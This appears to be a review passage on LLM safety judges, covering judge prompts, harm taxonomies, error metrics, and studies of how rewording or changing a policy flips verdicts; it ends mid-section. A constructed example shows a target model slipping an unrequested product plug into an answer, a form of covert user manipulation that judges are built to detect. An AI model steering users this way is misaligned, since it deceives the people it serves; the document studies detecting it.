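# How LLM safety judges depend on their prompts, category lists and assumed base rates

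## What a safety judge is told before it judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the output of another model, called the target model, and returns a verdict or a score. In safety work the verdict is usually "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with the name of the harm. Developers use judges to test a model before release and to filter its output once it is in use. Auditors use them for open-ended auditing, which means searching a model's behaviour for problems that nobody has specified in advance.

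LLM judges took over from human raters because there were too many answers for people to grade. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs AI benchmarks, grades a chatbot on its answers to 12,000 prompts. At a minute per answer, one rater would need 200 hours to grade one chatbot, and would have to start again for the next version. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, the paper behind that benchmark, say that human rating typically gives the best labels but does not scale, and that its judgements are hard to repeat. They use human raters only on a small sample, to check the judges. Judges are also flexible. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that people can give a judge a new task by rewriting its instructions.

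The instructions given to a safety judge are called the judge prompt. Llama Guard, a judge that Meta released in December 2023, has a simple one. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) divides it into four parts. The first part is a numbered list of violation categories, each with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe within it. The second tells the judge whether to assess the user's message or the model's reply. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the output format, which requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the codes of any violated categories on the second. Because the first word is a single token (the unit in which a model writes text), its probability can also serve as a score, and an operator can raise or lower the threshold for an alarm.

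The safety policy, which some papers call a rubric, is the part of the prompt that defines what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and four to six short borderline examples. It suggests a total of 400 to 600 tokens, advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. The guide's sample policy covers dangerous stunts and teenagers. It allows a news summary about injuries from viral challenges but prohibits a cheerful remark about passing out in one. OpenAI released a set of such policies as ready-made prompts in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

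### One answer under three prompts

Suppose a user asks how to clear limescale from a kettle. The target model correctly explains how to boil diluted vinegar in it, then adds, "Most people find vinegar leaves a taste, though, so I'd just get the Brightwell sachets." The brand is invented. The user did not ask for a product, and nothing in the answer shows whether anyone is paying for the mention.

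Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, wrote judge prompts that fit this case. They study "hidden intentions", a model's covert attempts to steer its user, and sort them into ten categories.

One of their prompts names commercial manipulation and lists five forms of it, including stealth product placement, described as "Casual mentions of products that seem like friendly advice". The judge has little more to do than compare the last sentence of the kettle answer with that description. In category-specific judging like this, the prompt names the single kind of misbehaviour to look for.

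With another prompt, the judge gets a short definition of all ten categories and must decide whether the response contains a hidden intention of any kind. Two of the categories are relevant to the kettle example: undisclosed product placement and made-up consensus, which the prompt illustrates with the phrase "most people think". The other eight are irrelevant, but the judge has to check the response against them too, and each is another chance to find fault with a harmless sentence.

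In category-agnostic judging, the prompt omits the category list. Its only question is whether the response contains hidden intentions, defined as subtle ways to influence, manipulate or mislead. The prompt also includes six cues, among them vague phrasing, unwarranted authority and persuasion techniques, with an instruction to look beyond them. No cue mentions products or advertising, so the judge has to infer that the auditor would count an unrequested brand name as a hidden intention rather than a helpful tip.

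Small differences in wording also matter in the category-specific setting. To detect emotional manipulation, the prompt from Srivastav and colleagues ends by asking whether the response is emotionally supportive, and a "no" means the response is flagged. A judge that takes the question literally would flag a curt factual answer, which is neither supportive nor manipulative.

### Where the category lists come from

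A taxonomy is a fixed list of harms, usually with a definition of each. No authority issues these lists. Because no standard existed, Inan and colleagues drew theirs up from risks that developers commonly consider and called it a "sample taxonomy".

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how MLCommons drafted a hazard taxonomy over ten weeks, refining its definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts. The paper also compares the taxonomy with 17 others and predicts frequent updates. For version 1.0, a working group open to anyone chose 12 hazards by consensus.

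Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to test attacks meant to make a model misbehave. They had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful behaviours by hand. The benchmark's seven categories only sort these behaviours. The classifier that judges each response also receives the exact behaviour in question, which is a stronger hint than any category name.

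| List | Categories |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 2023 | Violence and hate; sexual content; guns and illegal weapons; regulated or controlled substances; suicide and self-harm; criminal planning |
| MLCommons AILuminate 1.0, 2025 | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons; intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; specialized advice; sexual content |
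| HarmBench, 2024 | Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion; chemical and biological weapons and drugs; copyright violations; misinformation and disinformation; harassment and bullying; illegal activities; general harm |

Two safety policies can use the same category name but define violations differently. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, when someone hints at self-harm, any reply that fails to link to health resources is a violation, however supportive it is. The MLCommons definition covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a supportive reply without links passes. MLCommons also counts medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation, and raters must ignore whether the advice is correct.

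Some category lists are adapted from others. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven so that each class keeps enough training examples, and leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unsettled. Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous the content is. If two judges use categories adapted from the same list, their agreement is poor evidence that the list is complete.

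Neither Llama Guard's list nor the MLCommons list has a category that covers covert advertising, so a judge that keeps to either should pass the kettle answer. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to keep to the supplied list by deleting the violated category from the prompt in some training examples and changing the correct label to "safe". A "safe" verdict is therefore supposed to mean that the response violates nothing on that list.

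OpenAI's guide calls such judges "prebaked" because their definitions are built in. OpenAI's own gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run, takes a written policy and the content to classify as separate inputs, and reasons about how the policy applies to the content before it answers. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional safety classifiers, which are never given a policy. They infer what counts as a violation from thousands of examples labelled by people, so a policy change requires retraining, whereas a judge that reads its policy at run time needs only an edited document.

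The division between judges with fixed categories and judges that read a policy is not strict. Llama Guard also reads guidelines from its prompt, and Inan and colleagues intended users to substitute their own, optionally with two to four examples per category. *GSPR* (2025), which proposes a judge for unfamiliar policies, still classes Llama Guard's taxonomy as fixed. Researchers also give existing category lists to policy-reading judges. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gave gpt-oss-safeguard the 14 hazard categories of later Llama Guard versions, and *CourtGuard* (2026) gave it the MLCommons policies. General-purpose chat models can also act as judges with only a prompt. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used six of these, with a prompt containing six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refuses, is safe and gives warnings.

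### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 responses and found 100 of them harmful. A judge then goes through the same 1,000.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the judge misses, here 20/100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, 90/900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80/170, or 47%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80), or 0.59.

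Plain accuracy is 89%, which sounds respectable until one notices that a judge that passed everything would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A judge that flagged 17% of the responses at random would agree with the human labels in 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.890 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

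Kappa can also measure agreement between two judges when the correct labels are unknown, but it can be low despite high raw agreement if almost every label is the same. For example, if two judges each flag two responses out of 100 but never the same ones, they agree on 96% of the responses and have a kappa just below zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore report both raw agreement and chance-corrected figures.

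Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items in which the behaviour is actually present. In the table it is 10%. FPR and FNR do not depend on prevalence, as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless items stay the same, but the other measures do. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scored 500 harmful and 500 harmless responses, precision would rise from 47% to 89%, F1 from 0.59 to 0.84 and kappa from 0.53 to 0.70.

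### Three things called a prior

In statistics, a prior is the probability of something before seeing the evidence. For a safety judge's verdict, the prior is the prevalence of unsafe content, which rewording the judge prompt does not change. Evaluators can count it in a labelled test set, but in a deployed system someone has to assume it.

Srivastav and colleagues, however, use "strong priors about the manipulation type" to mean the hint in the prompt that names what to look for. An auditor can delete this hint.

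The word can also mean the line between safe and unsafe that a judge learned in training and applies whatever its prompt says. This is the trained-in boundary. OpenAI's traditional classifier has only this boundary, since it reads no policy. A chat model used as a judge presumably has one too, because its developers trained it on which requests to refuse. Changing the boundary requires training the judge further or replacing it.

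All of these affect the judgment of the kettle answer. The prevalence is how often the target model inserts a product plug. The hint is the line about stealth product placement. The trained-in boundary is whatever the judge learned in training about when a recommendation becomes an advertisement, which nobody has written down.

### Four uses of a verdict

How good a judge has to be depends on what people do with its output. The least demanding use is picking transcripts for a human to read. Recall matters most here, because nobody reviews a harmful transcript that the judge misses, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read. Precision determines the workload. With the judge in the table, a person reads 170 transcripts to find 80 harmful ones. OpenAI uses a model in place of the human reader for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant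 content and a slower reasoning model reviews it. Auditing tools such as Anthropic's Petri also use judge scores to guide what a researcher reads.

Ranking models makes a different demand. HarmBench compares them by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the classifier finds the behaviour. For any judge, the share of items it flags is

flagged share = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × prevalence

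If a judge's false positive and false negative rates are the same for every target model and add up to less than 1, the share of responses it flags rises with the true share of unsafe responses. The judge then ranks the models correctly, even though every figure is wrong. The ranking can be wrong if the judge is more lenient with one model than with another. Ghosh and colleagues use a jury of several judges partly because a single judge might favour systems from its own developer.

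Estimating how often something happens requires an accurate absolute rate. The judge in the table flags 17% of responses when 10% are harmful. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate, (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10, but only if the error rates measured on one labelled set also hold for the new material.

Declaring a behaviour absent is the hardest of the four, because a judge's misses may not be independent. If they were, a judge with a 20% FNR would miss three real cases in a row less than 1% of the time, and a clean result over many transcripts would be reassuring. But when a behaviour falls outside the list in the prompt, or on the wrong side of the boundary learned in training, the judge can miss every case for the same reason. For example, a judge that applies only the MLCommons hazards could read any number of kettle answers without flagging the sachets.

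## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

The three prompts for the kettle answer gave the judge different amounts of detail about what to look for. Researchers have also tried a smaller change, rewording the instructions without changing their substance. Ideally, this would not change any verdicts. The experiments below keep the judged text the same and count flips or measure how much the overall share of "harmful" verdicts changes. A flip is a change of verdict on the same item when only the prompt has changed.

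### Twelve prompts, one definition of harm

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts that all define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour named in the test. Half the prompts tell the judge to split a response into claims and check each one, and the other half ask for one overall assessment. Half give the judge an expert persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator, and half only state the task. Each of the four combinations has three wordings.

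Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout. It graded one response from each of six target models, including itself, to each of 400 HarmBench behaviours. Zhang dropped the 4.6% of verdicts that could not be parsed automatically, which left 27,485.

DeepSeek V3 was the target most affected by the prompt. These are the percentages of its responses that the judge called harmful:

| Prompt style | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
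|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall assessment, expert persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall assessment, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The lowest and highest figures are 24.2 percentage points apart, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.4 to 28.7. The figures for the three prompts in the top row span 20.1 points, even though all three prompts ask for the same procedure from the same kind of expert.

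Wording 3 gives the highest rate in every row. Its average for DeepSeek V3 is 35.8%, against 24.3% for wording 1 and 18.6% for wording 2, yet it doesn't look any stricter. In the row for claim-by-claim prompts without a persona, wording 1 begins "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and wording 3 begins "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". A 14-point difference would be hard to predict from that change. Zhang's appendix prints these system prompts but only summarises the accompanying user messages, so those messages could also be the cause.

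The deliberate design choices mattered less. Averaged over all targets, the harmful rate was 13.6% with overall assessment and 10.7% with claim-by-claim checking. It was 12.9% without a persona and 11.4% with one. A target's harmful rate varied across prompts by 13.4 points on average, but GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 and MiniMax M2's by 4.2. The judge rarely called either model's responses harmful under any prompt.

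Rankings held up better than rates. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean tau between prompts was 0.89 (0.80 to 0.96), which means that the rankings from two prompts differed, on average, on fewer than one of the 15 pairs that six models make. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 as the safest, with one tie.

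The order of the middle-ranked models was less stable. Zhang redrew the 400 behaviours at random 1,000 times and counted a pair of models as reversed if any two of the 12 prompts ranked them differently, so one prompt that differed from the rest was enough. GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 were reversed in 83.6% of the redraws, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%. In the rates Zhang measured, Sonnet looks worse than GLM-5 under only two prompts, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. The two models are nearly tied, but results from a single prompt would appear to rank them.

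A developer choosing between DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2 would make the same choice with any of the 12 prompts, but the estimated share of DeepSeek V3's answers that are harmful ranges from about one in eight to three in eight, depending on the prompt.

### How much of the swing is copyright

The effect of rewording the prompt differed across HarmBench's categories. The share of responses that the judge labeled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the prompts for copyright, 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons, 3.5 for cybercrime, 3.1 for illegal activities and 1.6 for general harm. It did not change for harassment.

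Averaged over the six targets, the overall rate rises from 5.7% under the most lenient prompt to 17.6% under the strictest, a swing of 11.9 points. Copyright accounts for roughly four-fifths of that swing. It supplies 100 of the 400 behaviours, so its own swing of 39.6 points can move the overall rate by at most 39.6 × 100/400, or 9.9 points. By the same calculation, the other six categories together can add at most 2.7 points, so copyright must account for at least 9.2. Without the copyright behaviours, the average rate would have moved by at most 3.5 points.

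This estimate is rough because Zhang's rates by category average 9.4% but the rates by prompt average 12.2%, and both should describe the same verdicts. Zhang also gives no category figures for individual targets, so copyright's share of the 24.2 points for DeepSeek V3 is unknown.

Still, the calculation narrows the headline finding considerably. Zhang suggests that copyright responses are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The shared definition also fits them badly, because a page of song lyrics isn't "actionable information" in the ordinary sense. The judge has to decide what the rule means for such cases, and small differences in wording may change its verdict. The remaining categories are steadier, but 4.3 points is still large relative to the average rate for chemical and biological weapons, which is only 5.5%.

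Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the experiment shows that the prompts lead to different verdicts but not which prompts lead to wrong ones. Wording 3 might be too strict, or it might be the only wording that lets the judge catch what a careful human would. Zhang accepts this and calls current benchmarks "under-specified" rather than inaccurate.

In a supplementary experiment, Zhang gave three judge models different prompts. GLM-5 received all the wording 3 prompts and flagged 14.2% of responses, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. GLM-5's higher rate could come entirely from the prompts rather than from stricter judging, since Sonnet flagged 17.0% with wording 3 in the main experiment.

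### Separating rewording from jitter

A judge can also change its verdict when given the identical prompt again. Jitter is the rate at which this happens. It persists even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Zhang ran each prompt once and so could not measure jitter. Jitter can hardly explain a 20-point shift in an overall rate, but it matters a great deal for counts of individual flips.

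Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) designed the test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* around this problem. Their judges read trajectories (records of what an AI agent received and did) and label each one "safe" or "unsafe" under a policy with six rules. Of the 500 trajectories, 300 come from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, two public collections with human labels. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol (the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family) judged subsets.

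For each trajectory, another model rewrote the policy in five ways. Three of the rewrites should preserve its meaning. One changes the sentence structure, one substitutes synonyms, and one moves exceptions to the front. For example, a rule that forbids sharing private information without verified authorization becomes, with the exception first, a rule that accepts sharing once someone has verified the authorization and otherwise treats it as a violation. The other two rewrites alter the policy slightly. One weakens "must not" to "should avoid", and the other describes safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, which can change the default verdict in doubtful cases.

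Three annotators then compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the force of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict, and how serious a risk must be to count. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that all six were unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

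This is a much stronger guarantee than Zhang's, but it isn't perfect. In the paper's example of synonym substitution, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent", and both changes might alter the legal meaning.

Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times and took the share of disagreeing pairs as the jitter rate. They subtracted it from the flip rate:

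excess flips = flips after rewording − jitter

The reference verdict for each trajectory is the majority verdict from the three original runs. A majority verdict varies less than the verdict from a single run, so subtracting the full jitter rate probably over-corrects slightly.

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, three equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exception moved | Flips, strict to lenient | "Unreasonable" share of flips |
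|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changes after equivalent rewrites were jitter. Without the subtraction, it would look like one of the least stable judges, because it changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdict when an identical prompt was repeated, so almost all of its changes after a rewrite were responses to the new wording.

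Moving the exception had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, with 9.1% excess flips (3.2% to 14.6%), and on Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the experiment, Weng and colleagues set 5% as the level at which excess flips would matter in practice. Three judges exceeded that level when the exception moved, but only Gemini 3 Flash did when results from the three equivalent rewrites were pooled.

Gemini 3 Flash also often returned malformed output, which a program can't read as a verdict. The 7.6% figure excludes those cases, and counting each of them as a flip raises it to 26.6%.

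The effect also appeared in a third collection of trajectories, ATBench, but was weaker. Excess flips there were 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.4-mini again showed none. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant text to the policy (a version number and review notes), 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe, though they did not subtract jitter from these figures.

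### When the verdict ought to change

A judge that ignored its policy would pass the rewording test perfectly, so Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, covering the same six kinds of violation. Under the strict version, sharing any user data is unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient, and doubtful cases count as unsafe. Under the lenient version, an unsafe verdict requires either clear evidence that authorisation was missing or significant harm, and doubtful cases lean towards safe.

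Changing the threshold in the instructions from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Of the 516 flips across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so these judges clearly respond to the threshold.

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the strict-to-lenient flips outnumber the excess flips from moving an exception by at least five to one. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The milder change from "must not" to "should avoid" supports it better. That change produced excess flips of 4.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, about the same as moving an exception, and none for DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect of a small real change in the rule can therefore be hard to distinguish from the effects of wording.

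In the strict-to-lenient test, the judges often changed their verdicts on cases where the human labels stayed the same, a result that gets little attention in the paper. ASSEBench gives each trajectory one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Gemini 3 Flash flipped its verdict on 30% of clear cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 31%, GPT-5.4-mini on 59% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 68%. Some mismatch is to be expected because the human standards and the judges' policies are different texts. The flips went in the right direction, but their number looks far too high. In practice, the choice between "any violation" and "clear and significant violations" may affect an agent's measured safety more than any paraphrase does.

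### Are the "unreasonable" flips more than jitter?

Some instability is acceptable on ambiguous cases, where people also disagree. Weng and colleagues therefore label a flip "unreasonable" if it happens on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite. By this definition, between 18% and 43% of the flips by the four smaller judges were unreasonable.

A case that counts as clear because both human labels match can still be hard to judge. In one example, an agent republished an article from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 also called this safe in all three runs under the original policy, but called it unsafe after the synonym substitution and after the exception was moved. According to the website, copyright belonged to the author and reuse was subject to conditions. The judge cited those conditions when it changed its verdict, so the rewording again affected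 a judgment about copyright.

Rewording the prompt can also correct a mistake. In another of their examples, an agent rightly refuses an illegal request, but the judge calls this unsafe in every run of the original prompt. Moving an exception in the prompt changes the verdict to safe, which is correct but still shows that the judge is inconsistent.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most interesting case. It shows no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips count as unreasonable, and Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that problems remain in a frontier model. The 31% is a share of all flips, though, and they did not subtract jitter from it. Sol was tested in the same configuration as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose ASSEBench samples had 100 clear and 50 ambiguous cases. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent ones. If a judge flipped purely at random, equally often on every case, the unreasonable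 share would be

100/150 × 3/5 = 40%

Sol's 31% is below that. A judge unaffected by rewording would be expected to produce this figure if its verdicts varied between identical runs a little less than twice as often on ambiguous cases as on clear ones. The figure is therefore no evidence of anything beyond random variation. That variation is still a fault, since two identical runs of Sol disagree on 6.3% of cases, but running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce it without changing the prompt.

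The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between judges. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench cases were ambiguous, so random flipping would have given it a share of only 30%, and part of its apparent advantage comes from the sample. The jitter-corrected rate on clear cases is a better measure. It is 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. These effects are modest, but all four are distinguishable from zero. Weng and colleagues don't report this rate for Sol.

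### Judge Cards

Weng and colleagues propose a Judge Card, a short standard report to publish alongside a judge's accuracy, to make such differences visible. It records the model version and date, the policy, the settings, how the evaluators handled unreadable output, the number of repeat runs, the jitter rate, the excess flips for each kind of rewrite, and the size and direction of the strict-to-lenient change.

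The card also carries a single number, the Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

Negative excess flips and negative scores count as zero. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, Sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.47 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.28. Gemini 3 Flash scores from 0.03 to 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable output.

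This number is less reliable than the rest of the card. Sol loses points only through the unreasonable share, which jitter can explain. The researchers set the weights by their own view of how much each fault matters. They also chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero, which inflates the reported difference between judges ("by more than a factor of 20"). Without that factor, the highest and lowest scores would be 0.94 and 0.81.

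The individual entries are more useful, if they describe the policy in use. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips among the four smaller judges to the most, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's excess flip rate fell to 0.5%, while its jitter rose from 0.7% to 7.6%. Cards also go out of date. A later collection with the same protocol and the original policy gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 0.48 instead of 0.28, possibly because the provider had updated the model.

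### Paraphrases and scoring in other kinds of judging

Broader tests of paraphrasing come from research on judges that rate ordinary answer quality rather than safety. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing prompts for judging dialogue, question answering and summaries and had a model write four paraphrases of each. They tested five judge models on 12 datasets. They measured agreement among all five versions of a prompt with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

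Repeated runs of an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. The judges averaged 0.40 according to the paper's table and 0.24 according to its text. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but both figures are far below the human one.

Rankings were least stable when judges scored the correctness of answers to factual questions from one dataset, where one might expect the most stability. The mean Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.18, and three of the four alternative prompts changed which model came first. In one dialogue task the ranking never changed. Agreement on individual answers was among the highest for the factual questions, so the most likely explanation for the unstable rankings is that the four models were nearly tied, as GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 were in Zhang's experiment.

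Other researchers look at similar numbers and call the judges stable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had judges rate how complete a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5, then removed the list of valid scores from the prompt. About 30% of scores moved by one point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, however, either both prompts matched the human score or neither did for 88.7% of the 495 scores. Li and colleagues describe their system as "highly robust" on this basis.

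Their measure is lenient, since it counts a judge as consistent when it gives a 2 under one prompt and a 3 under the other and the human gave a 5. The remaining 11.3% is larger than any excess flip rate in the table above, though Li and colleagues did not subtract jitter and scored on a finer scale. Much of the disagreement over whether judges are stable comes from using different measures.

A related objection is that crude scoring exaggerates models' sensitivity to prompts. According to Weng and colleagues, Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of this sensitivity disappears when an LLM judge, rather than a simple heuristic, scores the answers. Their argument was about the models that judges evaluate, but crude scoring can also make judges look less stable than they are. Gemini 3 Flash looks more than three times as unstable if every unreadable reply counts as a changed verdict. The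 effect remains for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose output was always readable and which still show excess flips after jitter is subtracted.

### What a better prompt buys

According to Subasic and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed that a persona, clear separators around the score and step-by-step reasoning bring judges closer to human ratings and reduce their bias towards longer answers. That evidence comes from judging general chat quality. For safety, Zhang found that giving the judge a persona lowered the rate of harmful verdicts by 1.5 points, but without human labels we can't tell whether this made the judge more or less accurate.

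Searching for the best phrasing improves a judge's agreement with human ratings very little. Subasic and colleagues compared the correlation between judge and human scores for the default prompt and its four paraphrases on the three datasets with public human ratings. The default ranked fourth, fourth and third out of five. Switching to the best paraphrase raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.44 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.49 on another, and not at all on the third.

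The best paraphrase also varied by dataset. One version came first on two of the datasets and another on the third, and the confidence intervals for all five overlapped. A prompt that scores best on one dataset probably does so by chance, and so has no advantage to carry over to the next. This evidence is only about paraphrases, and a prompt that adds definitions or worked examples might do better. None of these four studies tuned a safety prompt on one human-labelled dataset and tested it on another, which would be the most useful experiment for a developer with a carefully tuned judge.

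Combining several prompts helped more than choosing one of them. Averaging the scores from all five versions raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 on the three datasets. Accepting a score only when more than half the prompts gave it raised the correlation to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, but this method appears to drop answers without a majority score, which are presumably the hard ones. When Subasic and colleagues used the average for those answers, the correlation was higher than with plain averaging on one dataset and lower on the other two. They did not compare five prompts with five runs of one prompt, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone.

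Running five prompts costs five times as much as running one, so Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when a single prompt would be enough. This cut the cost to about twice that of one prompt and still recovered 86% of the decisions that all five would have reached. They found that extra prompts helped less with yes-or-no judgements, the kind most safety judges make, because the default prompt already agreed with the majority in 94.7% of cases.

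Zhang recommends that benchmarks publish the exact judge prompt and report the range of results over several wordings. Readers would then have seen that DeepSeek V3's harmful rate could be 13% or 37% depending on the wording, and a breakdown by category would have shown which categories depended on it most. Averaging the 12 prompts would give a steadier figure for copyright, but someone would still have to decide whether a paraphrased song lyric counts as harmful, because the definition leaves that open.

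## Experiments that change the definition of unsafe

In the rewording experiments, verdicts on copyrighted material probably shifted because the definition of harm didn't settle such cases. A more exact definition helps only if the judge applies it. To check whether it does, an experimenter has to change the definition of unsafe while keeping the judged text the same.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition of unsafe for 13 judges. Ten are general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three are safety classifiers: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

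They split each verdict into two steps:

verdict = g(h(message), policy)

The judge first works out which harm category a message belongs to, if any, and how severe it is (step h), then applies the policy to that reading (step g). Context-sensitivity concerns step h and is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt also explains something in the message. Steerability concerns step g and is the share that change when the policy changes. Neither measures whether the changes are correct, so the researchers also report accuracy.

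The researchers focused on verdicts about user requests, though the judges also assessed model replies. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests written by native speakers of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and 310 of them are unsafe under the base definition. NovelPrompts has 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024. The researchers also used 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark of replies to harmful requests.

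The base definition covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Content in these categories is unsafe if its severity is high, and neutral information counts as low severity. For their own two datasets, annotators recorded the category and severity of every item, so the correct verdict under a new policy follows from the existing labels. There were five conditions:

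| Condition | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| No definition | The judge decides |
| Base definition | High-severity content in any of the five categories |
| Variant A | As in the base definition, except that all sexual content is unsafe and all self-harm content is safe |
| Variant B | Any mention of the five categories, including neutral information |
| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

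### Most verdicts did not move

Deleting the base definition changed average accuracy by at most about 0.02. Under variants A and B, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts on MultilingualPrompts, although the new policies required changing more than 15%. Under variant B, for example, the verdict on a request for self-harm support resources should change from safe to unsafe. Accuracy against the new labels fell by up to 0.15.

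Judges that were less steerable under one variant tended to be less steerable under the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so a developer can't rely on accuracy to choose a steerable judge.

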